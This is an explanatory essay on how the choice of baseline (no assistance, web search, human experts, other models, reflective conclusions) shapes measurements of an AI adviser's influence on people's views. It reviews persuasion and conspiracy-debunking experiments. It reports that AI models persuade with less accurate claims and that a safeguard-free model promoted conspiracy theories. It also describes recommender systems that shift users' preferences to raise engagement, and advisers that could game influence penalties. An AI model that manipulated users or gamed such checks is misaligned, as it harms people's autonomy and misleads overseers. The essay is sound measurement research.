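# Choosing the baseline against which an AI adviser's influence is measured

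## What a baseline is, and how it turns a change of view into a verdict

An AI adviser is a conversational AI system that a person consults while forming a view, for example on a tax, a vaccine or the ethics of eating meat. To measure its influence, researchers compare the views its users end up with against the views those users would have held in some other situation. The view a person would have held in that other situation is the *counterfactual baseline*, or baseline for short. Researchers have to choose the other situation, and the same conversation can count as a large influence, a small one or none depending on their choice.

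There are five main candidates for the baseline. Four are views the person might have reached without the AI adviser, whether with no assistance, by searching the web, by asking a human expert, or by talking to an AI model with different training or instructions. The fifth is the *reflective conclusion*, the view the person would reach after careful, informed and unhurried thought, which few people get the chance to complete.

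This has some practical importance. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics. Most experiments on AI influence, including theirs, concern political views. Fewer concern moral views, where there is no agreed answer to check the result against.

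### From two ratings to an effect

In the usual experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, consult the adviser, and then rate it again. The difference between the two ratings is the *shift*. In the first of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had people rate one of ten British policy stances, randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and had them rate the stance again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

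When a person's view shifts after they consult an adviser, some of the shift might have happened anyway. In their classic *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley present testing a single group once before and once after as a "bad example" of a design, because it leaves several rival explanations open. Outside events may change people's minds between the tests. In a 1940 classroom study, France fell while the students were reading Nazi propaganda, and this seemed a likelier cause of their changed attitudes than the reading. People also grow tired or bored, taking the first test can change their answers to the second, and scorers' standards can drift.

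Regression to the mean is the last and least intuitive rival explanation on Campbell and Stanley's list. They construct artificial scores for a population that averages 10 and does not change as a whole, with a correlation of 0.5 between first and second scores. The people who scored 7 on the first test average 8.5 on the second, even though nothing has happened to them, because a very low score is partly bad luck that does not repeat. A researcher who recruits people because they hold a view strongly should therefore expect their second ratings to be milder on average, with or without a chatbot.

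How much each of these matters depends on the experiment. Campbell and Stanley regard outside events as a nearly trivial problem when an experiment takes only an hour or two, so such events are unlikely to distort the results of a 14-minute chat but could well distort those of a follow-up two weeks later. Repeated testing and regression to the mean threaten short studies just as much as long ones. People can also change considerably without any intervention. *Quasi-Experimental Research*, a textbook chapter, cites a review in which depressed patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15% on average before they received any treatment.

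According to *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, 101 participants reported a weaker commitment to eating meat after a brief conversation with ChatGPT-4o than before it. They also reported weaker beliefs that eating meat is necessary and natural, though not that it is normal or nice. The chatbot may well have caused these changes, but answering the first set of questions might also have changed participants' later answers, by making them think about the subject or guess what the researchers were interested in. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these explanations. The paper describes the study as a proof of concept, which seems about right.

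The statistician Paul Holland gave the general form of the problem. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, argues that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. For one person, the effect of the AI adviser relative to a baseline b is

Y(AI) − Y(b)

where Y(AI) is the rating the person would give after consulting the adviser and Y(b) the rating the same person would give in situation b. Nobody can observe both. Once someone has talked to the adviser, the rating they would have given without it is out of reach, and Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One way round it is to assume that the missing value equals something already known. Whoever reads a shift as an effect does exactly this, by assuming that without the adviser the person would have stayed at the first rating. Holland allows that such assumptions can be reasonable (few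 people doubt that a light would have stayed off had they not flicked the switch), but he counts them as untestable, and opinions are less stable than light bulbs.

The other way round is to give up on the individual and estimate an average. Researchers divide participants at random into groups, called arms. One arm consults the AI adviser. Another, the *control arm*, gets the comparison condition, which may be nothing at all or an *active control*, a similar but irrelevant activity such as chatting with an AI about travel. The effect is then the difference between the averages of the arms:

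E[Y(AI)] − E[Y(b)]

Here E is the average over the whole population in question. Random assignment lets the control arm stand in for the missing half of the comparison. Because chance alone decides who goes into which arm, the arms are similar on average in everything that came before assignment, including traits nobody measured. Anything that would have happened anyway, such as a news event or regression to the mean, happens in both arms, so subtracting one average from the other removes it.

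*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) applies the same formula to conversations with AI and lists four conditions under which the difference between arm averages equals the effect. Each arm must be a well-defined intervention. One participant's assignment must not affect another participant's answers. Assignment must be independent of how people would respond, and every arm must have some chance of receiving participants. A competent randomised experiment usually meets all four.

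Fresh and Shin also stress that the formula yields only the effect of *assignment* to a conversation partner, since participants partly shape the conversation that follows. In their example, researchers assign a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down and the troll escalates it, so they have very different conversations with the same chatbot. The difference between arms therefore does not isolate the effect of rudeness or of any particular argument. This limit matters less for judging an adviser, because a developer releases a system rather than a transcript. The developer's critics want to know something close to what Fresh and Shin call the policy effect, which is the effect of deploying one conversational system rather than another.

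Even with random assignment, researchers keep the first rating because people start from very different places, and knowing where each began makes the estimate more precise. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, compared designs in six studies and found a substantial gain in precision with little or no bias. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* cautions that all six used convenience samples of rather experienced survey takers.

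Researchers must also choose Y, the thing they measure, and an effect on one measure need not extend to another. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes 53 people who discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements, and four more with a control agent. Their moral ratings moved in the intended direction for the first four scenarios and did not change for the others. Their views on punishment did not change for either set. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when real incentives were at stake. A shift on a 0–100 scale is evidence about a stated view and may predict conduct poorly.

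### Comparing two messages, or a message with none

Two kinds of experiment use this formula, and people often draw a conclusion from one that only the other supports. In a message-against-none design, one arm receives a message meant to persuade and the other receives none. The result shows whether the message changed people's views, but not which part of it did so. In a message-against-message design, the arms receive messages that differ in some respect. The result shows whether the difference matters, but not whether either message changed anyone's views. If version A ends 5 points above version B, A may have persuaded people while B did nothing, or A may have done nothing while B pushed people the other way.

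*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment in which an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed, compared other versions of the AI with a standard one, confusingly named the "Baseline treatment". A version told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced belief by about 7 points less than the standard one. A version told to be brief wrote roughly half as many words and did about as well. These comparisons suggest that the facts matter a good deal and the length much less. Measuring the effect of the dialogue as a whole requires a comparison with people who had no such dialogue.

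The difference between two messages' effects is often small even when each has a real effect. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 variations in how persuaders frame a message and concluded that the choice of form makes little difference. A near-zero gap between two AI models therefore does not show that AI advisers have little influence, since both may move people equally far. Likewise, a large effect measured against no message does not show that something specific to the model produced it. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30% of participants reversed a moral judgement after reading counterarguments from an AI, but it urges caution about crediting the AI in particular, because the study had no group that received counterarguments from a human.

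One experiment can compare two models both with each other and with a control. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a control arm and two models, one built on duty-based ("deontological") principles and the other on utilitarian ones, which judge acts by their consequences for overall welfare. People who used the duty-based model ended with a stronger duty-based inclination than the control arm, by 0.77 standard deviations. For those who used the utilitarian model, the difference from the control arm was −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. The control arm therefore shows that only the duty-based model detectably shifted people on this measure. With only the two models to compare, a researcher would have found a sizeable gap in duty-based thinking and might have supposed that each model pulled people its own way.

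The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how much an AI's measured influence can depend on the baseline. Compared with a chat on a non-political topic, ordinary people acting as persuaders moved ratings by 4.7 points, and elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3. The AI systems moved ratings 8.2 points more than the ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The influence of the same AI can therefore correctly be reported as about 13 points, 8 points or under 5, depending on whether the baseline is the non-political chat, an ordinary person or an elite debater.

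### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, several thousand people rate the statement "People alive today have a duty to make large sacrifices for people who will be born two centuries from now", and the average rating is 40. Researchers randomly assign them to five arms and collect a second rating. The last two columns give the distance between each arm's average and two possible reflective conclusions, 60 and 35.

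| Arm | Average after | Effect of the AI adviser relative to this arm | Distance from 60 | Distance from 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | 56 | | 4 | 21 |
| No assistance | 41 | +15 | 19 | 6 |
| Web search | 53 | +3 | 7 | 18 |
| Human expert | 56 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| Differently tuned model | 48 | +8 | 12 | 13 |

The average shift in the AI arm is 16 points. People with no assistance drifted upward by 1 point, so the effect relative to no assistance is 15. (Since all arms start from the same average, subtracting the shifts gives the same result as subtracting the final ratings.)

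Relative to web search, the effect is only 3 points, because people who searched made most of the same shift without a chatbot. This comparison suits the question of what chatbots change for people who already have a search engine. *Search or Chat?* (2026) describes a real experiment with this structure, in which people investigated debated topics with one tool or the other, but it focused on how well they reasoned and how many arguments they learned.

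The human expert moved people exactly as far as the AI did, so the AI's effect relative to the expert is 0. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* argues for this kind of comparison because many features that look troubling in an AI's advice may also be present in human advice. But the 0 is an average, so the AI may still have moved some people further than the expert would have and others less far, with the differences cancelling out.

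The comparison with the differently tuned model gives 8 points, the part that depends on how the developer trained or instructed the system. A developer deciding which version to release needs this figure and has little use for the 15.

Adding or averaging these effects would be a mistake, because all four come from the same result, the 56 in the first row, and each applies to a different question.

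### Steering and help

The figure "+15" measures how far people moved relative to a comparison group, but a movement of that size could be the best or the worst thing about the system. Turning any of the four numbers into a verdict on the adviser requires a standard. From here on, *steering* means influence that a given standard counts against the adviser, and *help* means influence that a given standard counts in its favour. A claim that an adviser's influence is steering is incomplete unless it names the standard.

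One simple standard treats the baseline as the place where people ought to have ended up, so any departure from it counts as steering. By this standard, the adviser in the example steers people by 15 points if the baseline is the unaided view of 41, and not at all if it is the expert's 56. Whether the standard is sensible depends on the baseline. A person who thinks that unaided opinion on the subject is mostly ignorance will not accept that anyone ought to be at 41, and will see some movement away from it as the whole purpose of asking for advice. That person might accept the expert's 56, but someone who suspects that experts on the subject lean one way will reject that as well.

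Under a different standard, the reflective conclusion, influence is help if it brings people nearer to what they would think after careful reflection, and steering if it takes them further away. Suppose the reflective conclusion is 60. People with no assistance end up 19 points below it and users of the AI adviser only 4 points below, so the adviser has helped. If the reflective conclusion is instead 35, people with no assistance end up 6 points above it and users of the adviser 21 points above. The same effect of +15, from the same conversations and ratings, then counts as steering.

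Using the reflective conclusion as the target still requires a control arm, because "nearer" means nearer than some alternative. With 60 as the target, the adviser brings users 15 points nearer than no assistance does, 3 points nearer than web search does, and no nearer than the human expert does. The average can also be close to the target even when no user is. If half the users end at 20 and half at 92, their average is 56, only 4 points from 60, but every user is at least 32 points away. And different people may have different reflective conclusions, in which case a single target for the whole group is already a simplification.

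Standards can also concern how an adviser influences someone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the person can scrutinise, from manipulation, which bypasses the person's capacity to reason. On the paper's account, manipulation wrongs people even when the resulting belief is harmless. By that standard, an adviser could lead someone to exactly the conclusion they would have reached on reflection and still be guilty of steering. (The paper itself uses "steering" to mean the instructions that researchers give to the model.) Its experiments also show that a control arm need not be neutral. Participants in the control arm read information cards that favoured one side, as the model did in the other arms, so the measured effect is the difference between having a conversation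 and reading one-sided material.

Four of the five comparisons work the same way for the question about future people as for a question about taxes, because they require only ratings and random assignment. The choice between 60 and 35 is different. It depends partly on facts, such as how much harm present emissions will do in two hundred years, and better evidence could narrow that part down. It also depends on whether people who do not yet exist have the same claim on us as people who do. Two careful and well-informed people can disagree about that however long they think about it, and then one will see the same 15 points as help while the other sees them as steering.

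## Comparing with no assistance

Many experiments on AI influence use as their baseline the view a person would have held without advice. The best argument for this choice is that it captures all of the adviser's influence, including any effects its developer did not intend. An adviser can change someone's view through its arguments, omissions or tone, or simply by getting the person to think about the subject. A comparison with another source of advice misses any influence that the two sources share.

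This baseline also requires no assumptions about what good influence is. Two researchers who disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat can still agree that people who consulted the adviser ended up 8 points higher than people who did not. They need a shared view of ethics only to agree on whether that difference is good.

### Three versions of "no assistance"

Researchers use three versions of the no-assistance baseline. Some use the person's *starting view* and attribute any change from it to the adviser. Others use a *passive control*, a group that rates its views twice and does nothing in between. A third option is an *active control*, usually a group that chats with an AI about an unrelated topic.

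| Baseline | What the comparison removes | What remains in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting view | Differences in where people began | Outside events, regression to the mean, being asked twice, thinking time, talking to a machine, the advice |
| Passive control | Also outside events, regression to the mean and being asked twice | Thinking time, talking to a machine, the advice |
| Active control | Also the general effects of chatting with a machine | Time spent thinking about the subject, the advice |

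Asking people twice can make them more or less likely to change their answer. Someone who has just answered 70 may repeat it to seem consistent, or may realise on the second attempt that it was a guess. A control arm that gives both ratings corrects for this, but not for an interaction between the first rating and the advice. If stating a view first makes people defend it against the adviser, that effect will appear only in people who have an adviser. The six studies by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston suggest that this is usually a small problem.

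Talking to a chatbot might itself change people's opinions because it is novel, flattering or tiring, or because they guess that the researchers expect them to change their minds. Comparing with an irrelevant chat controls for the first three fairly well, but less well for the guessing, because someone who has just discussed holidays has little reason to think that the researchers expect a new opinion on immigration.

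Thinking time is harder to account for. People who spend nine minutes discussing a wealth tax with an adviser also spend that time thinking about the tax, unlike a control group that sits idle or chats about holidays. Researchers could remove this difference by asking another group to think or write about the tax alone for nine minutes. They should do so if they want to know whether the adviser's arguments changed people's views. But someone deciding whether to release the adviser should count the effect of the extra thinking, since most users would not otherwise have sat down to think about the tax. The distinction probably matters more for moral questions, where people can change their minds just by noticing that two of their own convictions conflict.

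An active control can also contain relevant material. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the other after the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. The participants were 472 and 1,042 American adults who held conspiratorial views about the event. Some talked to an AI that tried to reduce their belief, some talked to an AI about an irrelevant topic, and some read a list of the known facts. Compared with the irrelevant chat, the persuading AI lowered belief in the theory that participants had described in their own words by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points.

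On that measure, reading the facts accounts for only a point or so of the effect. Trust in the official explanation of the Kirk assassination, by contrast, rose by 5.1 points relative to the irrelevant chat but by only 2.2 relative to the list of facts. The second difference is too small to distinguish from zero, so Costello and colleagues cannot rule out that reading the list raised trust as much as the conversation did.

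Researchers can also add an arm to isolate one possible cause of an effect. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) describes an experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories with 1,224 American adults. One group had a debunking conversation with an AI, another chatted with it about working from home, and a third was only told that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory. The third group lets researchers separate the effect of the conversation from that of disapproval. Talking to an AI probably does little by itself, since the AI in *Just the Facts* was much less effective when it argued without evidence.

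### The levers experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured influence against no assistance in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments in which British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part.

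Each participant rated their agreement with a political stance on a three-item scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The AI then argued for the stance, using one of eight strategies, such as storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values, or supplying as much information as possible. Participants had to stay for two turns and could continue for up to ten, averaging seven turns and nine minutes. They then rated their agreement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

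The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's side. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved them 11.8. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to pick out the most persuasive combinations of AI model, training and instructions. They estimated that these had an effect of 15.9 points, and of 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with the stance. A month after the first experiment, 36 to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

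They also varied the features they called levers:

| Lever | Change in the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the model's initial training | +1.6 points |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | +2.3 points |
| Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence, compared with telling it only to be persuasive | +2.3 points |
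| Giving the AI information about the participant | +0.4 points |

Some participants only read a 200-word message written by an AI. A message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points relative to the control group, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points further. So a competent leaflet would also produce a good part of the effect an AI adviser has when measured against no assistance. This is not a problem with the baseline, which is meant to capture everything, but it does mean that the 9.4 points are not the effect of conversation alone.

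The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, unlike an ordinary adviser. The participants were also paid crowd-workers, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people outside a survey would sit through many long political discussions with an AI. The figures are therefore better evidence of what a persuasive AI can do than of what happens when someone asks a chatbot how to vote. But an adviser can have an effect without trying to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that offered facts without otherwise seeking to persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

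Larger effects often came with less accurate information. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute, which helped run the experiments, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that as a model makes more claims, it may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones. An adviser can therefore show a larger effect compared with no assistance while telling people more falsehoods.

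### Moving people towards the truth and away from it

In the best-known experiment of this kind, an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The researchers gave both to GPT-4 Turbo and told it to persuade the person that the theory was false. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The control group had a similar conversation with the same AI on a neutral topic.

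Belief in the chosen theory fell by 21% in the treatment group and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. In a second experiment, the falls were 19% and 3%, a difference of 12.3 points. In the first experiment, the researchers found no significant loss of the effect after two months. The control groups had also written out their theory and their reasons for believing it, talked to a machine and rated their belief twice, so the small falls in their belief suggest that these steps together had little effect.

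According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the journal has issued an expression of concern about the study behind these figures, while the researchers say that a reanalysis supports their findings. Meagan Phelan writes in a summary for the journal's publisher that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a code-merging error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues deposited corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and still put the average reduction at about 20%. The more exact figures above come from the original manuscript and may change somewhat.

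Two years later, some of the same researchers tested whether an AI could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans across four experiments each named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, average belief started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results, with a rise of 11.9 and a fall of 12.9.

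This study had no control arm. Its effects are changes from the starting view, which the researchers justify by pointing out that beliefs in earlier studies' control groups had hardly changed. That is reasonable, but it matters for how the 25.7-point gap between the two groups divides between promotion and debunking. The size of the gap doesn't depend on it, because with random assignment any change that would have happened anyway should be about the same in both groups. Suppose that without any relevant advice belief would have fallen by 3%, as it did in the second control group of 2024, or about 1.6 points from a start of 55. Promotion would then have had an effect of 15.2 points and debunking 10.5, rather than the two being about equally strong.

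The true drift, which a control arm would have measured, was probably smaller. The 2024 participants had to believe their theory to take part, so some of the fall in their belief may have been regression to the mean, which should matter less for people who start near the middle of the scale. But a drift of a point or two is enough to cast doubt on a claim that truth and falsehood are equally persuasive, because that claim depends on two effects being similar in size.

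Costello and colleagues needed information from outside the comparison to tell which of the two shifts was an improvement, because neither a control arm nor a starting view could have shown this. An automated fact-checker classified 91% of the participants' theories as false, so raising belief in them mostly made people less accurate. Participants' opinions of the AI did not reveal which shift was the improvement. They thought the AI promoting the theory had better arguments, offered more new information and was more collaborative than the one debunking it.

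The study's later experiments are somewhat encouraging. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, promoting conspiracy theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking them still lowered it by 11.0. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored or refused the instruction to promote a theory, and people assigned to the version given that instruction ended up believing the theory 14 points less. But requiring accuracy did not eliminate the harm, and some of the remaining effect seems to have come from true facts that the AI selected and arranged to suggest a false conclusion.

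On a moral question such as whether eating meat is wrong, a fact-checker could test each AI's claims about farms and nutrition, but nobody can look up whether a person's initial agreement was too low or too high.

### When the baseline becomes a limit

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose using the no-assistance baseline to restrain a system as well as to measure its influence. They study software that chooses which posts or videos to show people. Such a system can increase engagement by finding things that users like, or by changing users so that they like things that are easy to supply. A system that plans many steps ahead has more opportunity to change its users.

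The method has three steps. First, the designer trains a model of users on records of past behaviour and uses it to predict how an unreleased system would change people's preferences. Second, the designer picks some "safe shifts", changes in preference that seem unlikely to be a problem, and measures how far the predicted changes depart from them. Third, the designer trains the system with a penalty for departing from them.

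In the mathematics, a user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers, u(t), and so is the item they choose, x(t). The value of the item to the user is the product of the two, x(t)·u(t). The distance between the user's predicted preferences and the safe ones is

D = Σ E[x(t)·u(t) − x(t)·u_safe(t)]

where Σ adds up all the time steps and E is an average over what might happen. In words, one takes the items that people choose under the system and asks how much those items are worth to the people they have become, and how much they would have been worth to the people they would otherwise have been. If the first figure is much higher, the system has changed people to fit its content.

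Carroll and colleagues offer two candidates for the safe preferences. The first is the user's *initial preferences*, which treats any change from them as suspect. They call this "very crude" because people change for many reasons of their own. The second is *natural preference shifts*, which are ideally the changes that would occur in a user who could see and digest all available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. No such user exists, so the researchers approximate having no recommender system by using a user who receives random recommendations.

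Each row in the following table describes one kind of system. The columns give the total value of the items users chose, judged by their current preferences (ordinary engagement), their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations.

| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
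| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system had the highest engagement, 7.49, but its content scored slightly below zero when judged by users' initial preferences, and lower still when judged by their natural ones. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and raised the other two scores to 6.21 and 4.57.

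All the users were simulated, and the researchers built regions into the simulation where users behave more predictably and are easier to please. This gave the long-horizon system an incentive to steer users there. The results show that the method can detect and reduce manipulation when manipulation benefits the system, but not how often it does so in real systems. A system trained on the two baseline scores can also be expected to do well on them.

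In the last row, oddly, users of the penalised long-horizon system chose items that suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). That might be tolerable in a video feed, but an adviser that catered to someone's former preferences would be a poor one. Carroll and colleagues themselves warn against a system that tries to keep people's preferences static.

The random recommender is even harder to apply to advice. An adviser that gave random arguments about abortion would hardly resemble having no adviser, since people would still be reading arguments about abortion. It wouldn't resemble the ideal user who has considered everything either. Short experiments with a conversational adviser also don't need the approximation, because a control group can go without the adviser.

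### Influence over a long relationship

The meaning of "no assistance" becomes less clear when a person consults the same adviser for months. Carroll and colleagues note that their choice of safe shifts corresponds to the choice of baseline in research on AI side effects, which studies how to stop a system from disrupting things outside its task. That research distinguishes three baselines, which can be adapted to advice as follows.

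* **Starting state:** the person's view before they first consulted the adviser.
* **Inaction:** the view they would hold today if they had never consulted it.
* **Stepwise inaction:** the view they would hold today if they had consulted it as they did until now but skipped the latest conversation.

Suppose someone talks to an AI adviser about the treatment of animals once a month for a year. They rate their agreement with the statement that eating meat is wrong at 30 out of 100 at the start and 70 at the end. New friends and a documentary would have raised their rating to 40 anyway, and each conversation adds a lasting 2.5 points. The adviser's influence is 40 points relative to the starting state, 30 relative to inaction, and 2.5 for each conversation relative to stepwise inaction.

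The 40 includes the effects of the friends and the documentary, so it overstates what the adviser did. The 30 is the adviser's full effect. The 2.5 is the right figure for deciding whether the latest conversation was unusual, but anyone who looked only at monthly figures could miss a large change in the person's outlook. The twelve monthly figures add up to 30 here, but they may not in a real case, because some effects fade and others appear late.

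The differences matter more if a developer trains the adviser to keep one of these numbers low. An adviser penalised for departures from the starting state can improve its score by talking people out of changes that came from their own lives. With inaction as the baseline, it can improve its score by undoing its own work. If it taught someone a relevant fact in March, for example, it would benefit from making them doubt that fact in April. Stepwise inaction doesn't reward this, because April's baseline already includes what the person learned in March. But for the same reason, the adviser receives only a small penalty each month for slowly pushing someone in one direction. A developer could reasonably use stepwise inaction in training and periodically check the result against inaction.

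Inaction is also the hardest of the three to estimate over a long period. Researchers would have to keep a randomly chosen group from using the adviser for a year, and people in that group might well use another adviser or pick up the original adviser's arguments from friends who use it. Stepwise inaction is easier to estimate, because researchers can withhold the adviser from a random selection of existing users for a week.

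### Whether anyone forms a view unaided

Some critics will say that this comparison assumes an unaided view that doesn't exist, because people get their views from parents, teachers, newspapers and friends. They will also say that if every departure from the baseline is influence, then so is everything a person learns.

The experiments do not require anyone to have an unaided view, though the critics are right that nobody has one in that sense. In the levers experiments, both the control group and the people who talked to the AI had British schooling, British newspapers and opinionated relatives, so the comparison concerns only what the conversation added. The objection does succeed against anyone who treats the control group's view as purer or more truly their own. It also becomes stronger with time. People can go without advice for ten minutes, but over a year they will ask someone else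 or use a search engine, and then "no adviser" means their *next-best alternative*, whatever they would have used instead.

This baseline also doesn't distinguish learning from other kinds of influence, which is appropriate for measurement. Someone who learns from an adviser that a medicine has been withdrawn, and stops wanting it, has been influenced a great deal and is better off for it. The lack of distinction is a problem only when people count every departure from the baseline as steering, because the ideal adviser would then be one that nobody learns anything from.

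One possible repair is to subtract what people learned and count only the rest as suspect. This could work reasonably well for factual questions, as the fact-checks of the conspiracy theories suggest, but it works only in part for moral ones. Someone who turns against eating meat because they found out how farmers keep pigs has clearly learned something. If an adviser instead convinced them that a pig's suffering matters as much as a person's, whether they learned something depends on whether that is true, and the adviser's critics will deny that it is.

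## Comparing with web search and reference works

People who lose access to an AI adviser usually still want an answer, so they look the question up. In the invented example about duties to future people, withdrawing the adviser from people who would otherwise search would undo only 3 of the 15 points. The argument for using search as the baseline is that an adviser is responsible only for what it adds to the reading people would have done anyway.

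The effect measured against no assistance is the sum of two others:

E[Y(AI)] − E[Y(none)] = (E[Y(AI)] − E[Y(search)]) + (E[Y(search)] − E[Y(none)])

In the example, 15 = 3 + 12, where 3 is what the chatbot adds to search and 12 is the effect of looking into the subject at all. Medical researchers reason similarly when they test a new drug against the standard treatment instead of a placebo, because the patients would be treated even without the new drug.

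Web search is a natural comparison for some of what people do with chatbots. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing account for 89.5% of what users type in political conversations with AI. A search engine can replace a chatbot for information seeking, but it won't draft a letter to the council. The comparison is also relevant to a concern raised in the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, that chatbots could leave people with a narrower or less reliable picture because they give one fluent answer instead of a list of different sources.

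### Four topics, two tools

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran a large experiment with this baseline, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. They estimate that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice, although only 9% of respondents listed chatbots among their sources of political news. Many more listed internet search (29%) and television (54%).

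For the experiment, the researchers recruited another 1,147 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. Some statements were true, some were false, and others expressed opinions, half of them progressive and half conservative. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Each person used it to research two of the four topics, chosen at random, and then rated all the statements again. The research took about 18 minutes with a chatbot and 20 with search.

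The two topics that a person did not research serve as that person's own control. They work much like a passive control arm, because a news event or a second round of the same questions should affect all four topics alike. If reading about immigration also changes someone's views on crime, the comparison will somewhat understate the effect of research.

| Outcome | Effect of research, both arms together | Extra effect of the chatbot |
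|---|---|---|
| Belief in true over false statements | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) |
| Agreement with progressive over conservative opinions | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) |
| Distrust over trust | −0.08 (−0.17 to 0.01) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |

The middle column shows how much more the gap in ratings between the two kinds of statement widened on researched topics than on the others. The last column shows how much larger that effect was with a chatbot than with search. The brackets give 95% intervals, the range in which the true value probably lies. The numbers are in log odds, not points on the rating scale, so a value of 0.23 means that research raised the odds of a higher rating for progressive opinions, relative to conservative ones, by about 26%.

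Research therefore made people better informed and also moved their opinions in a progressive direction. The shift in opinion was roughly 0.24 in the chatbot arm and 0.22 in the search arm. Without the search arm, a researcher would have concluded that talking to an AI pushes people to the left. The survey would have seemed to confirm this, since 63% of the chatbot users who reported a liberal or conservative influence on their views said it was liberal. But the chatbot's apparent effect nearly disappears when the baseline is search rather than no research, because people who used only a search engine moved about as much.

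The experiment does not show why research had this effect. The facts participants found may have favoured progressive conclusions, the most prominent sources may have leaned that way, or participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

### Is there really no difference?

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots increase political knowledge to the same extent as search. This claim of equivalence needs more support than an estimated difference close to zero, because an experiment too small to detect a difference will often produce that result too.

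The researchers decided in advance to treat any difference within ±0.05 as negligible. Under the usual rule, two treatments count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside that zone, and as different only if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The interval for knowledge, −0.09 to 0.13, extends past the zone on both sides, so it is inconclusive under this rule. The paper nevertheless cites the fact that the interval "fully encloses" the zone as further support for the finding of no difference.

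The intervals include differences large enough to matter. Suppose the average effect of research on opinions is the estimated 0.23. If the chatbot's extra effect is at the top of its interval, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.31 and search moved them by 0.15, so the chatbot was about twice as influential. If it is at the bottom, the chatbot moved them by 0.17 and search by 0.29. Fitting the interval for knowledge inside the zone would take about five times as many participants, even if the estimate were exactly zero, because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

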